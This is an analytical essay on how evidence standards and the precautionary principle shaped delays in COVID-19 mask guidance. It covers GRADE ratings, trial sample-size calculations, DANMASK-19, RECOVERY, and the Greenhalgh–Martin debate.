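# Precaution, evidence standards and delay in the COVID-19 response

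## What the dispute over proof and precaution was about

In the first half of 2020, health authorities had to choose protective measures against COVID-19 before anyone had tested them against the new virus. They disagreed about how much proof they needed before recommending a measure. The dispute covered face masks, whether the virus spread through the air, and the closing and reopening of schools, and it has continued since the emergency ended. Critics hold that people died because some authorities waited for proof they did not need, while defenders reply that acting without such proof also caused harm.

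The dispute was clearest over masks. On 6 April 2020 a group of researchers posted a review of 31 studies, 12 of them randomised trials. Mask wearers had caught slightly fewer respiratory infections than other people, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. The reviewers judged the evidence "not sufficiently strong to support the widespread use of facemasks" and asked for more trials. Three days later, in *Face masks for the public during the covid-19 crisis*, Greenhalgh, Schmid and colleagues (2020) considered much of the same evidence, including that review, and gave the opposite advice. They argued that governments should encourage people to wear masks at once, because deaths were rising steeply and masks were cheap. The two groups largely agreed on what the trials had found but disagreed about what to do while the findings were inconclusive.

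### How medicine ranks evidence

A randomised controlled trial assigns people, or whole groups such as households or villages, by chance to a measure or to a comparison. Chance evens out other differences between the groups, so researchers can attribute a difference in outcome to the measure. In an observational study, researchers assign nothing and only record, for example, who wore a mask and who fell ill. People who choose to wear masks may also keep more distance, so the effects of the two are hard to separate. Mechanistic evidence concerns how a measure or a route of infection works. It includes laboratory tests of which particles a fabric stops, the physics of exhaled air, and the reconstruction of an outbreak in a single room.

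Evidence-based medicine, a movement that began in the early 1990s, ranked these kinds of evidence. Djulbegovic and Guyatt (2017) reproduce its original hierarchy in *Progress in evidence-based medicine*. Randomised trials rank highest, followed by observational studies (cohort and case-control), reports of individual cases, animal research, laboratory research and, last, the experience of experts. Blunt points out in *The Pyramid Schema* that such rankings are older than the movement. The movement, however, brought them into medical schools and guideline committees around the world.

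The founders of evidence-based medicine were reacting to how badly doctors had been misled by clinical experience and by reasoning from physiology. Many patients who had had a heart attack were given drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because this was expected to reduce deaths. By Djulbegovic and Guyatt's account, the drugs killed more Americans than the Vietnam War did. Millions of healthy women took hormone replacement therapy on the hypothesis that it would protect their hearts, until randomised trials showed that it did not and that it increased breast cancer. Evidence-based medicine ranked mechanistic evidence low because plausible mechanisms had led to harmful treatments like these, which helps to explain why arguments from filtration and airflow were received so coolly in 2020.

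The movement's own texts, however, allow doctors to act without a trial in some cases. Sackett, Rosenberg and colleagues (1996), in *Evidence based medicine*, called the randomised trial the "gold standard" for judging treatments but added that some questions "cannot wait for the trials to be conducted". Where no trial existed, doctors were to use the next best evidence. GRADE, the rating system that succeeded the simple hierarchy in 2004, goes further. Raters grade a whole body of evidence from high to very low. They mark trials down for flaws, imprecision or a poor fit to the question, and can mark observational studies up when the effect is large. In a separate step, a panel decides what to recommend by considering the grade along with the size of the benefits and harms, people's values, cost and feasibility. More than 100 organisations use GRADE, including the World Health Organization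 (WHO). In principle, then, an authority could rate the evidence for a measure as weak and still recommend it.

### A principle written for pollutants

Those who wanted to act early appealed to the precautionary principle, which comes from environmental policy. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) lists early forms of the principle, including a 1987 declaration by ministers meeting on the protection of the North Sea. The ministers accepted that they might have to limit discharges of the most dangerous substances before science had clearly established a causal link. The best-known wording is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), which states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as ..." to put off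 cost-effective measures against environmental harm.

This principle is narrower than its reputation suggests. It rules out lack of certainty as an excuse for inaction, but only when the threat is grave and the measure is worth its cost. It doesn't specify which measure to take or how much evidence short of certainty is enough.

The European Commission extended the principle to human, animal and plant health and attached conditions. Decision-makers must first identify a possible harm and evaluate the science as completely as they can. Their measures should be proportionate, consistent with earlier ones, and based on a comparison of the costs and benefits of acting and not acting. The measures should also be provisional, with continued research and a review as results come in. The Commission held that a lack of proof of cause and effect does not justify inaction, but it also allowed that a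 "decision to do nothing may be a response in its own right", and it counted funding research and warning the public among the precautionary options. The European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2015), found no universally accepted definition of the principle, and Greenhalgh and colleagues took theirs from Wikipedia.

All these texts address the same kind of case, in which someone discharges a chemical or sells a product of uncertain safety and the state considers restraining it. In 2020, advocates of masks used the principle to recommend an action rather than restrain one. Both sides of the April 2020 argument already accepted that the virus was dangerous, so the open question was whether masks worked, whereas with a suspect chemical it is whether the threat is real. Principle 15 offers little help with the question about masks, because a measure has to have some effect before anyone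 can call it cost-effective.

The turn also let both sides claim to be cautious. Barosa, Jamrozik and Prasad (2023), in *The Ethical Obligation for Research During Public Health Emergencies*, treat the protective measure as the risky intervention. They argue that masks, closures and curfews affect whole populations, so a bad one can do more harm than a bad drug, and that at the start of an emergency net harm can be as likely as net benefit. They hold that governments have a duty to run randomised trials before, during and after such policies. Their practical proposal is milder. A government that acts without good evidence should plan how to get it and set dates in advance for reviewing it, which is close to what the Commission asks of a precautionary measure. The two sides still disagree about what an authority should do before any of that evidence exists.

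### Two ways to be wrong

An authority facing that choice can make two different mistakes.

| | The measure works | The measure does not work |
|---|---|---|
| **The authority adopts it** | People avoid infections | Needless action: people bear costs and side effects for nothing |
| **The authority does not adopt it** | Missed action: people fall ill who need not have | People are spared a useless burden |

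Evidence-based medicine developed as a defence against needless action, with the heart drugs as the model case. The Rio wording was meant to guard against missed action. A stricter evidence standard makes needless action rarer and missed action more common. Only better evidence reduces both, and gathering it takes time.

The table simplifies in one respect, because a measure can work and still achieve very little. In June 2020 the Norwegian Institute of Public Health assumed that masks cut the risk of infection by 40 per cent and calculated that, with so few cases in Norway, 200,000 people would have to wear them to prevent one new infection a week. An authority can decline to recommend masks for this reason without demanding more proof that they work.

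When the evidence does not settle a question, the outcome depends on the default, which is whatever people do or assume in the meantime. Anyone who wants to depart from the default bears the burden of proof, and the default stands if they cannot produce the evidence. In drug law, for example, a new medicine stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, so people are kept away from a possible danger while the evidence is lacking. The European Commission describes this arrangement as a deliberate reversal of the burden of proof, since for products that need no prior approval, users or public authorities may have to demonstrate the danger.

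The same rule has the opposite effect when applied to masks. In Europe and North America, the default was not to wear one, so the burden of proof fell on those who proposed masks, and a lack of evidence left people exposed to the virus. A default can also be a belief. Health agencies assumed at first that the virus travelled mainly in droplets that fall within a metre or two, so scientists who thought it was airborne had to prove their case. For schools, the default changed from open to closed during the crisis, and the burden of proof shifted from those who wanted to close them to those who wanted to reopen them.

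### Who decided, and when

The WHO issues guidance that governments may follow or ignore. Greenhalgh (2021), in *Miasmas, mental models and preventive public health*, reports that its position on preventing infection rested largely on the advice of one expert group. Most of the members were clinicians with a background in hospital infections and training in evidence-based medicine. In the United States the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) advised the public, while states and cities made most of the binding rules. Norway's Institute of Public Health had a similar advisory part. In the United Kingdom the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies, known as SAGE, put the science before ministers, and the ministers decided. The main steps of early 2020 came in this order:

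- **30 January and 11 March.** The WHO declared an international public health emergency and then a pandemic, on the dates given by FFI (2021), the Norwegian defence research institute.
- **End of March.** By now most countries had closed their schools.
- **4 April.** By this date the CDC had dropped its advice against masks for the public and was recommending cloth face coverings.
- **8 May.** Norway's institute still saw "no scientific basis" for general mask use, according to The Local's *Why is Norway not recommending face masks for the public* (2020).
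- **1 June.** Chu and colleagues published *Physical distancing, face masks, and eye protection to prevent person-to-person transmission*, a review for which the WHO had paid. They wanted randomised trials but thought the existing studies might inform interim guidance.
- **5 June.** The WHO advised governments to encourage fabric masks where the virus was spreading widely and people could not keep their distance.
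- **Early July.** By now more than 200 scientists had signed an open letter asking health bodies to recognise airborne spread.
- **24 July.** England made face coverings compulsory in shops.

### The claim, and what counts as delay

Greenhalgh makes the strongest form of the charge. She credits the hierarchy of evidence with saving many lives through rapid trials of drugs and vaccines. But she argues that applying the same rules to masks and airborne spread led authorities to discount mechanistic evidence and mistake a lack of proof for disproof, "with fatal consequences for some". She was a party to the dispute, as first author of the April 2020 appeal for masks. She also blames the belief that the virus spread by droplets. A committee sure of that would see little point in masks whatever it thought of trials, so the two causes need to be separated.

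*Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections*, a 2024 review, makes a direct counter-claim. It says mask rules spread because officials felt they had to do something, and that the strength of the evidence was secondary. If that is right, officials relaxed the evidence standard under pressure, and the complaint should be that the standard was too weak.

The evidence standard caused delay if an authority would have acted sooner had it accepted weaker or different evidence, with the same mask supplies, case numbers and political leadership. If it would have waited anyway, the standard was its stated reason for the delay but not the cause.

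Measuring delay also requires a starting point. Greenhalgh counts from a country's first documented case. She reports that countries that recommended masks within 30 days of that case had, on average, orders of magnitude fewer deaths than those that took more than 100 days. But the early group included places that differed from the rest in many other ways, such as their experience of earlier epidemics, and random assignment is designed to deal with such differences. Counting from the first case also classifies a country as slow even if it had hardly any virus to stop. Another method is to compare authorities with each other. The WHO changed its advice about two months after the CDC did, but this difference counts as a delay only if the CDC was right to move when it did. The end point is debatable too, since Greenhalgh dates the WHO's change of stance to December 2020, when it widened the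 advice it had given in June.

The fairest way to calculate delay is to count from the day when the available evidence justified the measure, given the harm that mistakenly acting or mistakenly waiting would have done, to the day the authority adopted it. This is harder than comparing calendar dates because it requires a judgement about how much evidence was enough. But it does not judge an authority's decision in April by what researchers learned in November, and it does not count a wait as delay when the evidence at the time gave good reason to wait.

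## How a demand for trials turns into delay

A guideline body can delay a protective measure without any of its members deciding to wait. It assesses a question in a series of steps, and at several of them a shortage of randomised trials can lead it to recommend continuing current practice. The WHO uses a procedure called GRADE, which it adopted in 2007. GRADE's rules give a panel more room to act on weak evidence than one would think from the arguments of 2020.

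### From the question to the advice

A panel begins by framing its question. The *GRADE Handbook* (Schünemann, Brożek and colleagues, 2013) tells panels to specify the people concerned, the measure, the alternative to it and the outcomes that matter. For masks, a natural question is whether healthy members of the public who wear them are less likely to catch the virus than those who don't. That question leaves out source control, because it counts infections only in the wearers. A panel that cares about protecting others has to name infections among the wearers' contacts as an outcome before the search for evidence begins. The handbook advises panels to choose outcomes by their importance, whether or not anyone has measured them. It also advises against fixing the type of study in advance, since observational studies may be the only ones available.

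Reviewers then search the literature and can exclude evidence before anyone has graded it. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical research, published a review of physical measures against respiratory viruses in 2011. According to Greenhalgh, the reviewers who updated it at the start of the pandemic excluded all the evidence on masks except 14 randomised trials. Only one of these dealt with masks worn by the public, and it did not concern COVID-19. The reviewers found no firm evidence that masks work and called for larger trials.

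Next, raters grade the certainty of what remains, separately for each outcome. GRADE has four levels:

| Certainty | What it means |
|---|---|
| High | The true effect almost certainly lies close to the estimate |
| Moderate | The true effect is probably close, but could be substantially different |
| Low | The true effect may be substantially different |
| Very low | The true effect is probably substantially different |

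Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high rating, and evidence from observational studies starts with a low one. Raters mark evidence down for flaws, imprecision, a poor fit to the question, inconsistent results, and signs that unwelcome results went unpublished. They can move observational studies up if the effect is large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden it. To gain one level for a large effect, the measure must at least halve the risk; to gain two, it must cut the risk by more than four-fifths. Evidence that a measure prevents a fifth of infections therefore gains nothing for effect size, however many observational studies agree.

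Schünemann and colleagues accept that mechanistic evidence from the laboratory can be of high quality, for instance when it shows which antibiotics a strain of bacteria resists. But under this scheme they rate evidence one or two levels lower when it measures a stand-in for the outcome that matters to people. A measurement of how many particles a fabric stops would normally be rated lower, because it is a stand-in for infections.

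A modestly effective measure that nobody has tested in a trial is therefore usually graded "low". This grade means that the true effect could be much larger or smaller than the estimate. Agencies leave out much of this when they write for the public. In March 2020 the WHO stated that healthy people did not need a medical mask "as there is no evidence of its usefulness in protecting them". Muller (2021), in *Masks, mechanisms and Covid-19*, compares this with the advice of December 2020, when the WHO recommended masks in some community settings "despite the limited evidence". By then the agency had accepted that limited evidence can support a recommendation.

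From the start, GRADE allowed panels to recommend measures on low-certainty evidence. A panel can make a strong or weak recommendation for or against a measure, restrict the measure to research, or make no recommendation. A weak recommendation in favour requires only that the benefits probably outweigh the harms. Schünemann and colleagues urge panels to get over their discomfort and recommend something even when certainty is low, citing an American task force's remark that decision makers "do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence".

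Strong recommendations based on low-certainty evidence are meant to be rare. The handbook lists five situations that may justify one. In each, the panel would have little to regret if it turned out to be wrong. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, a study of national guidelines, points out that only two of the five are grounds for recommending action, while the others are grounds for recommending against it. One of the two is a threat to life, and MAGICapp's *When to make strong recommendations based upon low or very low confidence* gives the example of avian influenza, for which the WHO strongly recommended the antiviral drug oseltamivir. The only evidence came from seasonal influenza, but many patients were dying and no effective alternative existed.

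The WHO had often used this freedom. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence*, a survey of its guidelines, counted 289 strong recommendations, 160 of them based on evidence of low or very low certainty. A follow-up, *World Health Organization strong recommendations based on low-quality evidence*, found many of these inconsistent with GRADE's guidance. *Addressing Challenges When Applying GRADE to Public Health Guidelines* reports that public health panels have justified such recommendations by citing long experience of a measure without harm, a pressing need for it, or confidence in other kinds of evidence, such as modelling. Advocates of masks in 2020 could have offered all of these reasons, though opponents would have disputed the claim of no harm.

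So a panel can act without trials. Their absence leaves the default in place, and people unmasked, when reviewers exclude every other kind of study, when an official shortens "low certainty" to "no evidence", or when a panel declines to recommend anything. The same happens when a panel recommends a measure only for use in research. The handbook allows the panel to add a strong recommendation against using the measure elsewhere.

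A weak recommendation can also delay action. Schünemann and colleagues expect it to require "substantial debates" among policymakers, and they want clinicians to help each patient choose according to the patient's own values. Individual choice suits a drug, whose benefits and side effects fall on the same person, but it suits source control poorly, because the wearer puts up with the mask while other people get most of the benefit.

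### How many people a trial needs

"No evidence of an effect" can mean that studies were too few or too small to tell, whereas "evidence of no effect" means that studies were precise enough to rule out any worthwhile effect. A trial's size largely determines which of the two it can provide.

Suppose that 2 per cent of the people in the comparison group catch the virus during a trial, and that the measure cuts this by a fifth, to 1.6 per cent. The usual formula for the number of people needed in each group, or arm, is

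n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ is the share infected without the measure (0.02) and p₂ the share infected with it (0.016). The figure 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent. The figure 0.84 gives the trial 80 per cent power, meaning it would detect a real effect of this size four times in five. The term in square brackets measures how much the counts vary by chance, and equals 0.0353. The difference between the groups is 0.004, and its square is 0.000016. The trial therefore needs about 17,300 people in each arm, or nearly 35,000 in all.

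A trial with 3,000 people in each arm would have only about a 21 per cent chance of detecting the same one-fifth reduction in infections. Otherwise it would report no significant difference, even though the measure worked. If the measure halved infections, however, 2,300 people in each arm would be enough.

The Danish mask trial of 2020 recruited 6,024 people. Matthews (2021), in *Mask mandates in light of DANMASK-19*, called it well powered, while Greenhalgh called it too small by an order of magnitude. Each description is fair for a different size of effect, because the trial was big enough to detect a halving of infections but much too small to detect a cut of a fifth. According to *COVID-19 false dichotomies and a comprehensive review of the evidence*, the result was compatible with anything from a 46 per cent fall in the odds of infection to a 23 per cent rise. It therefore counted against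 very strong protection of the wearer but did not rule out modest protection.

Financial Advisor's *Don't Expect Covid-19 Research To Deliver Certainty* quotes a letter that three public health researchers posted before the trial's results came out, in which they predicted a statistically insignificant finding "regardless of the true effect of masks". *How did the international public health establishment fail us on covid?*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, argues that a reader who takes such a finding to mean zero effect may end up worse informed than if nobody had run the trial.

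### Why behaviour is harder to test than a drug

The calculation so far assumes that researchers assign individuals to wear a mask or not and then count infections among them. Such a trial misses source control, which is the effect of masks in stopping infected wearers from passing on the virus. If this is the main effect, the people who benefit are colleagues, relatives and fellow passengers, most of whom are outside the trial. Those inside it may belong to either arm, which makes the infection rates in the two arms more alike. The medical site EMCrit gives the example of a trial in which researchers tell 3,000 people to wash their hands after using the toilet and another 3,000 not to. They would probably find no difference in diarrhoeal illness, because such illness is uncommon and handwashing mostly protects others. Readers could mistake that result for a reason to stop washing their hands.

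Researchers can randomise whole villages or schools to capture protection of others, but they then need more people, because infections cluster. An outbreak may sweep through one village and miss the next whether or not people wear masks, so 500 people in one village provide much less information than 500 people across the country. Statisticians multiply the original number by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each cluster and ρ measures how similar their outcomes are, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (identical). With villages of 500 and a ρ of only 0.01, the multiplier is about 6. The 17,300 people in each arm become roughly 104,000, spread over about 207 villages. A mask trial in Bangladesh was on this scale, with 600 villages and 300,000 people. *Much ado about something*, a commentary on trials of such measures, takes it as a sign that these trials may be feasible, but also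 of how much local support, money and organisation they need. Counting protection of others should make the measured effect larger, which reduces the number of people needed, but nobody knows by how much before the trial.

Poor adherence dilutes the result further. If only half the people assigned to masks wear them, and the others get no benefit, a cut of a fifth shrinks to a tenth. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, the number needed in each arm rises from 17,300 to about 73,000, before any allowance for clusters. *Masking for COVID-19 and other respiratory viral infections* argues that this dilution should not be corrected away, because a mask mandate is ineffective if people won't wear masks properly even when urged to, whatever masks do for those who wear them. That is a sound objection to a mandate, but it has less force against advice to individuals, who want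 to know what a mask will do if they wear it, or against a government that can raise adherence by handing out better masks.

Trials also take time, because researchers have to write a protocol, find money, obtain ethical approval, recruit participants, follow them, analyse the data and get through peer review. Schünemann and colleagues cite studies of earlier trials in which those with positive findings were typically published after four to five years and those with negative findings after six to eight. Pandemic research was much faster, but the Danish team followed each participant for only a month. Greenhalgh considers that far too short, because the antibody test took more than two weeks to turn positive. Trials also need more participants when infections are rarer. If other measures reduce the share infected in the comparison group from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, detecting a cut of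 a fifth takes about 70,000 people in each arm. Mask trials therefore produce results fastest where the outbreak is worst and are hard to run in countries that control the virus well.

Trials provided few answers. *Public health measures for covid-19*, an editorial on a review of 35 studies of such measures, notes that only one was a randomised trial. Two and a half years into the pandemic, Barosa and colleagues found just two published trials of community masking.

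### The critics of the trial standard

Greenhalgh (2020), in *Will COVID-19 be evidence-based medicine's nemesis?*, objected to the question being asked as well as to how the evidence was ranked. She argued that comparing a group that receives a measure with one that doesn't works well for drugs and vaccines, but less well for measures that change the behaviour of a whole population, because these interact with each other. Several may contribute to a good result in different ways even if none has a statistically significant effect on its own. She proposed asking whether a measure contributes, along with other factors, to a desirable outcome, and using case studies, natural experiments and rapid rounds of evaluation to find out.

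Greenhalgh's example was a report on masks from a group convened by the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences. The report drew on laboratory science, modelling and policy studies. Epidemiologists criticised the group for working unsystematically and for recommending action without an estimate of the effect from robust trials. Greenhalgh thought this criticism assumed that "unless we have randomized trial evidence, we should do nothing".

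Greenhalgh is right to reject that assumption, but her alternative also has a weakness. Almost any measure that has some effect "contributes", so the answer to her question is rarely no, and it does not help a government decide which of ten burdensome measures to drop. That decision requires an estimate of how much each one achieves. She left open whether the stricter or the looser standard had served the public better, to be judged in hindsight.

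*Arguments about face masks and Covid-19 reflect broader methodologic debates* (Pearce and Vandenbroucke, 2021) defends epidemiology's older practice of considering all the relevant evidence together. One of its methods, triangulation, compares studies whose likely errors run in opposite directions. If the studies still agree, those errors are unlikely to explain the agreement. Pearce and Vandenbroucke complain that raters using GRADE score observational studies so low that panels in effect ignore them. They cite a dispute over meat in which reviewers applying GRADE set aside nearly all the observational research, leaving two intervention studies of debatable relevance. The International Agency for Research on Cancer considered all the evidence and judged the link between processed meat and colorectal cancer convincing.

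They also suggest why an institution might stick to a score even when it doesn't have to. A regulator who follows a scoring system can show a paper trail in court instead of having to defend a judgement. This is plausible, but they give no case of a health agency that refused to recommend masks for this reason.

Muller argues most directly from mechanism. The virus travels in respiratory droplets, a mask blocks some of them, and fewer droplets mean less transmission if all else stays equal. He concludes that people should wear masks and that the burden of proof falls on anyone who disagrees. He takes a disappointing trial to suggest that all else did not stay equal, perhaps because wearers touched their faces or met more people, and not that the argument is wrong. He thinks officials should then tackle those habits and keep recommending masks. Muller also notes that authorities were inconsistent,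 because they recommended distancing and hand sanitiser on equally speculative grounds. He suspects that having no trials at all helped those measures, while inconclusive trials hurt the case for masks.

The inconsistency is a real problem for anyone who says that the evidence standard alone decided what authorities recommended. The main argument is weaker, because it gives the direction of the effect but not its size, and because no trial could count against it, since a defender can always blame some offsetting habit. Munro, in *The Pandemic Evidence Failure*, replies that after decades of research, doctors know how often a convincing mechanism fails to produce a meaningful benefit. In his view, reliance on mechanism left the field relying on observational studies, whose estimates of the effect of masks ranged from zero to 90 per cent.

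### The parachute comparison

Critics of the trial standard often bring up parachutes. In 2003 the *British Medical Journal* published a mock review by Gordon Smith and Jill Pell, who looked for randomised trials of parachutes and found none. Pearce and Vandenbroucke apply the example to masks. They argue that no trial shows that parachutes save lives, but everyone has good reason to think they do.

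The parachute comparison refutes the claim that without a trial there is no evidence, but it shows little more than that, because a parachute has an enormous effect. Nearly everyone who falls from an aeroplane dies without one and survives with one that works, and the result is known within minutes. No hidden difference between the two groups could account for such a gap. GRADE allows for this by rating evidence of very large effects two levels higher, and *Reevaluating Mask Effectiveness* notes that American and European drug regulators also rely on observational studies when the effect is large or dramatic enough. Such studies are less conclusive for a measure that prevents a fifth of infections, because slightly greater caution among mask wearers could produce a difference of that size. Handwashing is more like mask wearing than a parachute is, because its benefit is modest and goes largely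 to other people.

### Hydroxychloroquine, and the case for one standard

The best argument for insisting on trials came from the pandemic. In early 2020 the malaria drug hydroxychloroquine was widely promoted as a treatment for COVID-19, and many doctors prescribed it on weak evidence. In Britain, researchers set up RECOVERY, a large randomised trial that compared several treatments with usual care at the same time. *Effects of rapid recruitment and dissemination on Covid-19 mortality* records that the trial began recruiting on 19 March, nine days after the investigators submitted the protocol. By 8 June, 176 hospitals had enrolled 11,303 patients.

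The investigators announced on 5 June that hydroxychloroquine did not work, and their data suggested that it might do harm. On 16 June they announced that dexamethasone, a steroid, reduced deaths, mostly among patients who needed oxygen or a ventilator. Both results had taken less than three months, and doctors' impressions had not reliably distinguished the useful drug from the useless one. *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19* reports that large trials of this type later showed that ivermectin and convalescent plasma, which also had keen supporters, were ineffective.

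Matthews compares masks with hydroxychloroquine. Leading American scientists resisted public pressure over hydroxychloroquine and waited for trials, which proved them right. He asks why officials did not show the same restraint before recommending masks to everyone. Demanding the same standard of evidence for every measure has considerable merit. People who relax the standard for measures they find plausible will tend to relax it for the ones they favour, and hydroxychloroquine also had a plausible mechanism.

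But RECOVERY had advantages that no mask trial could have. Its patients were already in hospital, where staff could give the drug and record the outcome. The drug acted on the patient who took it, so researchers could randomise individuals. The outcome, death within 28 days, was also common. If a quarter of patients die and a treatment cuts that by a fifth, the formula above gives about 1,100 people in each arm, compared with 17,300 for the mask example with the same relative benefit. Waiting for a trial of hydroxychloroquine took eleven weeks. An equally firm answer on masks would have required a far larger trial, probably of whole communities, and much more time.

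The other differences between drugs and behavioural measures are less clear-cut. Greenhalgh argues that a new drug may be toxic while a mask is very unlikely to cause serious harm, so a mistaken recommendation does less harm. That is true of masks but not of every behavioural measure, school closures being one exception. In The Insight's *On Randomized Trials and Medicine*, the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci adds that the physics of exhaled particles is well understood, whereas the effect of a drug on a sick body often isn't. The physics is good evidence that masks reduce particles, but it can't be used to predict whether people will wear them or how many infections a given reduction in particles prevents.

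The case for trials also applies to behavioural measures, since plausible reasoning can mislead there too. But the case for doing nothing until the results are in is much weaker for these measures, and weakest for one that is cheap, low in risk and easy to withdraw. Even Tufekci, who thought masks could do without trials, called the failure to run them early a major failure of the American response.

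McCartney (2020), in *We need better evidence on non-drug interventions for covid-19*, described two ways to run such a trial. Researchers could randomise schools in an area either to carry on as usual or to receive masks and instruction, then count infections in each school and the surrounding community. Alternatively, all the schools could receive masks, but in a random order, which is called a stepped-wedge trial. *Much ado about something* warns that stepped-wedge trials are difficult with an infectious disease, because infections take weeks to spread and show up, and by then the next group of schools has started. An authority could recommend masks while running either trial, though the more schools in the comparison group follow the advice, the less the trial can show.

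## Masks for the public

In January 2020 the WHO told healthy people that they did not need masks, but by December it was advising them to wear one in most indoor public places. Researchers published only one trial of masks against COVID-19 in that time, and it was inconclusive. The advice must therefore have changed for reasons other than trial results, and the agencies gave most of those reasons in their guidance.

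### How the advice changed

The WHO's *Advice on the use of masks the community, during home care* (2020), dated 29 January, recommended medical masks for people with a cough or fever. It said others did not need one, since the agency had no evidence that masks would protect people who were not ill. It warned that needless mask wearing would cost money, strain procurement and create a "false sense of security" that might lead people to neglect handwashing. It also advised against cloth masks in all circumstances, without citing any evidence on them. This advice was consistent with the agency's view that the danger came from people who were visibly coughing or sneezing.

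The CDC abandoned that view in its *Recommendation Regarding the Use of Cloth Face Coverings* (2020), dated 3 April in its archive. It cited recent studies showing that many infected people had no symptoms and that others could pass on the virus before their symptoms began. If so, advice aimed only at people who felt ill would miss many infectious people. The agency recommended cloth coverings mainly to protect others, told the public not to use masks needed by health workers, and warned that a covering did not replace staying six feet apart. Greenhalgh and colleagues knew of no trial of cloth masks in the general public. In the nearest equivalent, a trial among health workers, cloth masks performed worst, but most of the other participants wore surgical masks, so the result could not show whether cloth was better than no mask.

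On 6 April the WHO still saw no evidence that masks protected healthy people in the community, and it wanted medical masks kept for health workers. But it now made no recommendation for or against cloth masks, and it listed points for governments to consider if they wanted to advise people to wear them.

The WHO changed its policy on 5 June, in *Advice on the use of masks in the context of COVID-19* (2020). It now advised governments to encourage masks in shops, workplaces, buses and similar places wherever the virus was spreading widely and people could not keep apart. It acknowledged that it still had no direct or high-quality evidence for this. It cited studies of spread by people without symptoms, a growing number of observational studies, people's values and preferences, and the difficulty of keeping a distance in many settings. It recommended cloth masks only to keep wearers from infecting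 others, and medical masks for people over 60 or with certain illnesses. It still listed a false sense of security as a possible harm, but it now also listed the opposite possibility, that a mask reminds people to take other precautions.

In the same document, most of the expert group supported continuous mask wearing by all clinical staff in areas where the virus was spreading, whatever patients they were treating. No study had evaluated this practice, but they supported it because they put a high value on preventing infections in hospitals.

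In December 2020, the WHO extended its advice in *Mask use in the context of COVID-19*, recommending that people wear a non-medical mask indoors even when they could stay a metre apart, unless the ventilation had been assessed as adequate. Ventilation does little about droplets that fall within a metre, so the new condition suggests that the WHO had begun to take airborne transmission more seriously.

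The United Kingdom moved more gradually. On 21 April SAGE concluded that there was, on balance, enough evidence to recommend cloth masks for short periods in enclosed spaces where people could not keep their distance. The Scottish government issued such advice on 28 April. The UK government did so on 11 May and also asked people to leave surgical masks and respirators to health workers. England made face coverings compulsory on public transport on 15 June and in shops almost six weeks later. It lifted the requirement in July 2021, which Greenhalgh called premature because cases were rising fast.

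### The argument of April 2020

Greenhalgh and colleagues published their appeal six days after the CDC's change and two months before the WHO's. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. COVID-19 is already doing serious harm, with no treatment or vaccine available.
2. Masks may reduce that harm, even though the direct evidence is unclear.
3. Masks cost little.
4. Governments should therefore encourage people to wear them now.

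Graham Martin, Esmée Hanna and Robert Dingwall responded later that month with a paper urging caution. Greenhalgh replied to them point by point in May, in *Face coverings for the public* (2020). Her paper restates their objections in her own words, so the summary comes from one side of the dispute, though she said she had tried to be fair.

The participants in this exchange disagreed about the second and third premises, and about whether a principle of precaution could support the conclusion at all. None of them disputed the first premise.

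#### Whether precaution can favour a measure

According to Greenhalgh, Martin and colleagues thought she had misused the precautionary principle, which people normally invoke to restrain something new. Greenhalgh accepted that this was the usual meaning but denied that it was the only one. She argued that avoiding an action that might cause harm and taking an action that might reduce existing harm are both attempts to prevent harm, and she saw a strong symmetry between them.

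The symmetry is real, but it supports her case less than she supposed, because opponents of masks can appeal to precaution too. A government then has to compare the two possible harms, so the argument depends most on the third premise, that masks have only minor drawbacks.

#### Whether masks could be expected to help

The best trial evidence in April 2020 came from influenza. Greenhalgh and colleagues cite a review by Xiao and colleagues that pooled ten randomised trials of masks. People assigned to masks had about a fifth less risk of confirmed influenza than the others (risk ratio 0.78, 95 per cent interval 0.51 to 1.20). The data were reasonably compatible with anything from roughly halving the risk to raising it by a fifth. Xiao and colleagues concluded that the trials did not support a substantial effect.

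Martin and colleagues called the evidence for masks very weak. They argued that the trials had shown no reduction in transmission and that people in the observational studies had often adopted other measures, such as handwashing, at the same time. Greenhalgh answered that nearly all of these studies examined whether a mask protects its wearer, in settings such as households, student residences, hospitals and pilgrimages. She was proposing masks as source control, to keep wearers from infecting others in public places. No trials had examined this, so she considered the existing ones irrelevant.

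Her distinction is sound and her critics should have addressed it, but "irrelevant" is too strong. Her own list includes one or two trials in which a sick person wore the mask and researchers looked for infections in the rest of the household. Also, if everyone wears a mask, protecting the wearer is part of the benefit.

In a model that Greenhalgh cited, if 60 per cent of people wore masks that were 60 per cent effective, each infected person would infect fewer than one other and the epidemic would shrink. That result depends on masks protecting the wearer as well as other people. Greenhalgh assumed that each infected person would otherwise infect 2.4 others. If masks blocked only the virus that wearers breathe out, they would stop 36 per cent of transmission, leaving 2.4 × 0.64, or about 1.5. Source control alone would therefore have slowed the epidemic considerably without ending it. The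 number of new infections per case falls below one only if masks also stop 36 per cent of the remaining transmission by protecting wearers, giving 2.4 × 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.98. The figure of 60 per cent was also optimistic for cloth. The WHO gave a range of 0.7 to 60 per cent for the filtration of cloth fabrics and masks, although Greenhalgh cited laboratory tests in which most double-layer fabrics stopped up to 90 per cent of droplets.

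Greenhalgh's account of transmission also changed later. In May 2020 she argued that the virus probably spread mainly in droplets, which cotton catches before they dry into smaller particles. In July 2021 she described airborne spread as the main route, and concluded that masks needed a close fit and that people should perhaps upgrade to FFP2 respirators. The mechanistic evidence for cloth was therefore less secure in 2020 than she presented it, though the change does not refute her case for masks, because cloth also stops some small particles.

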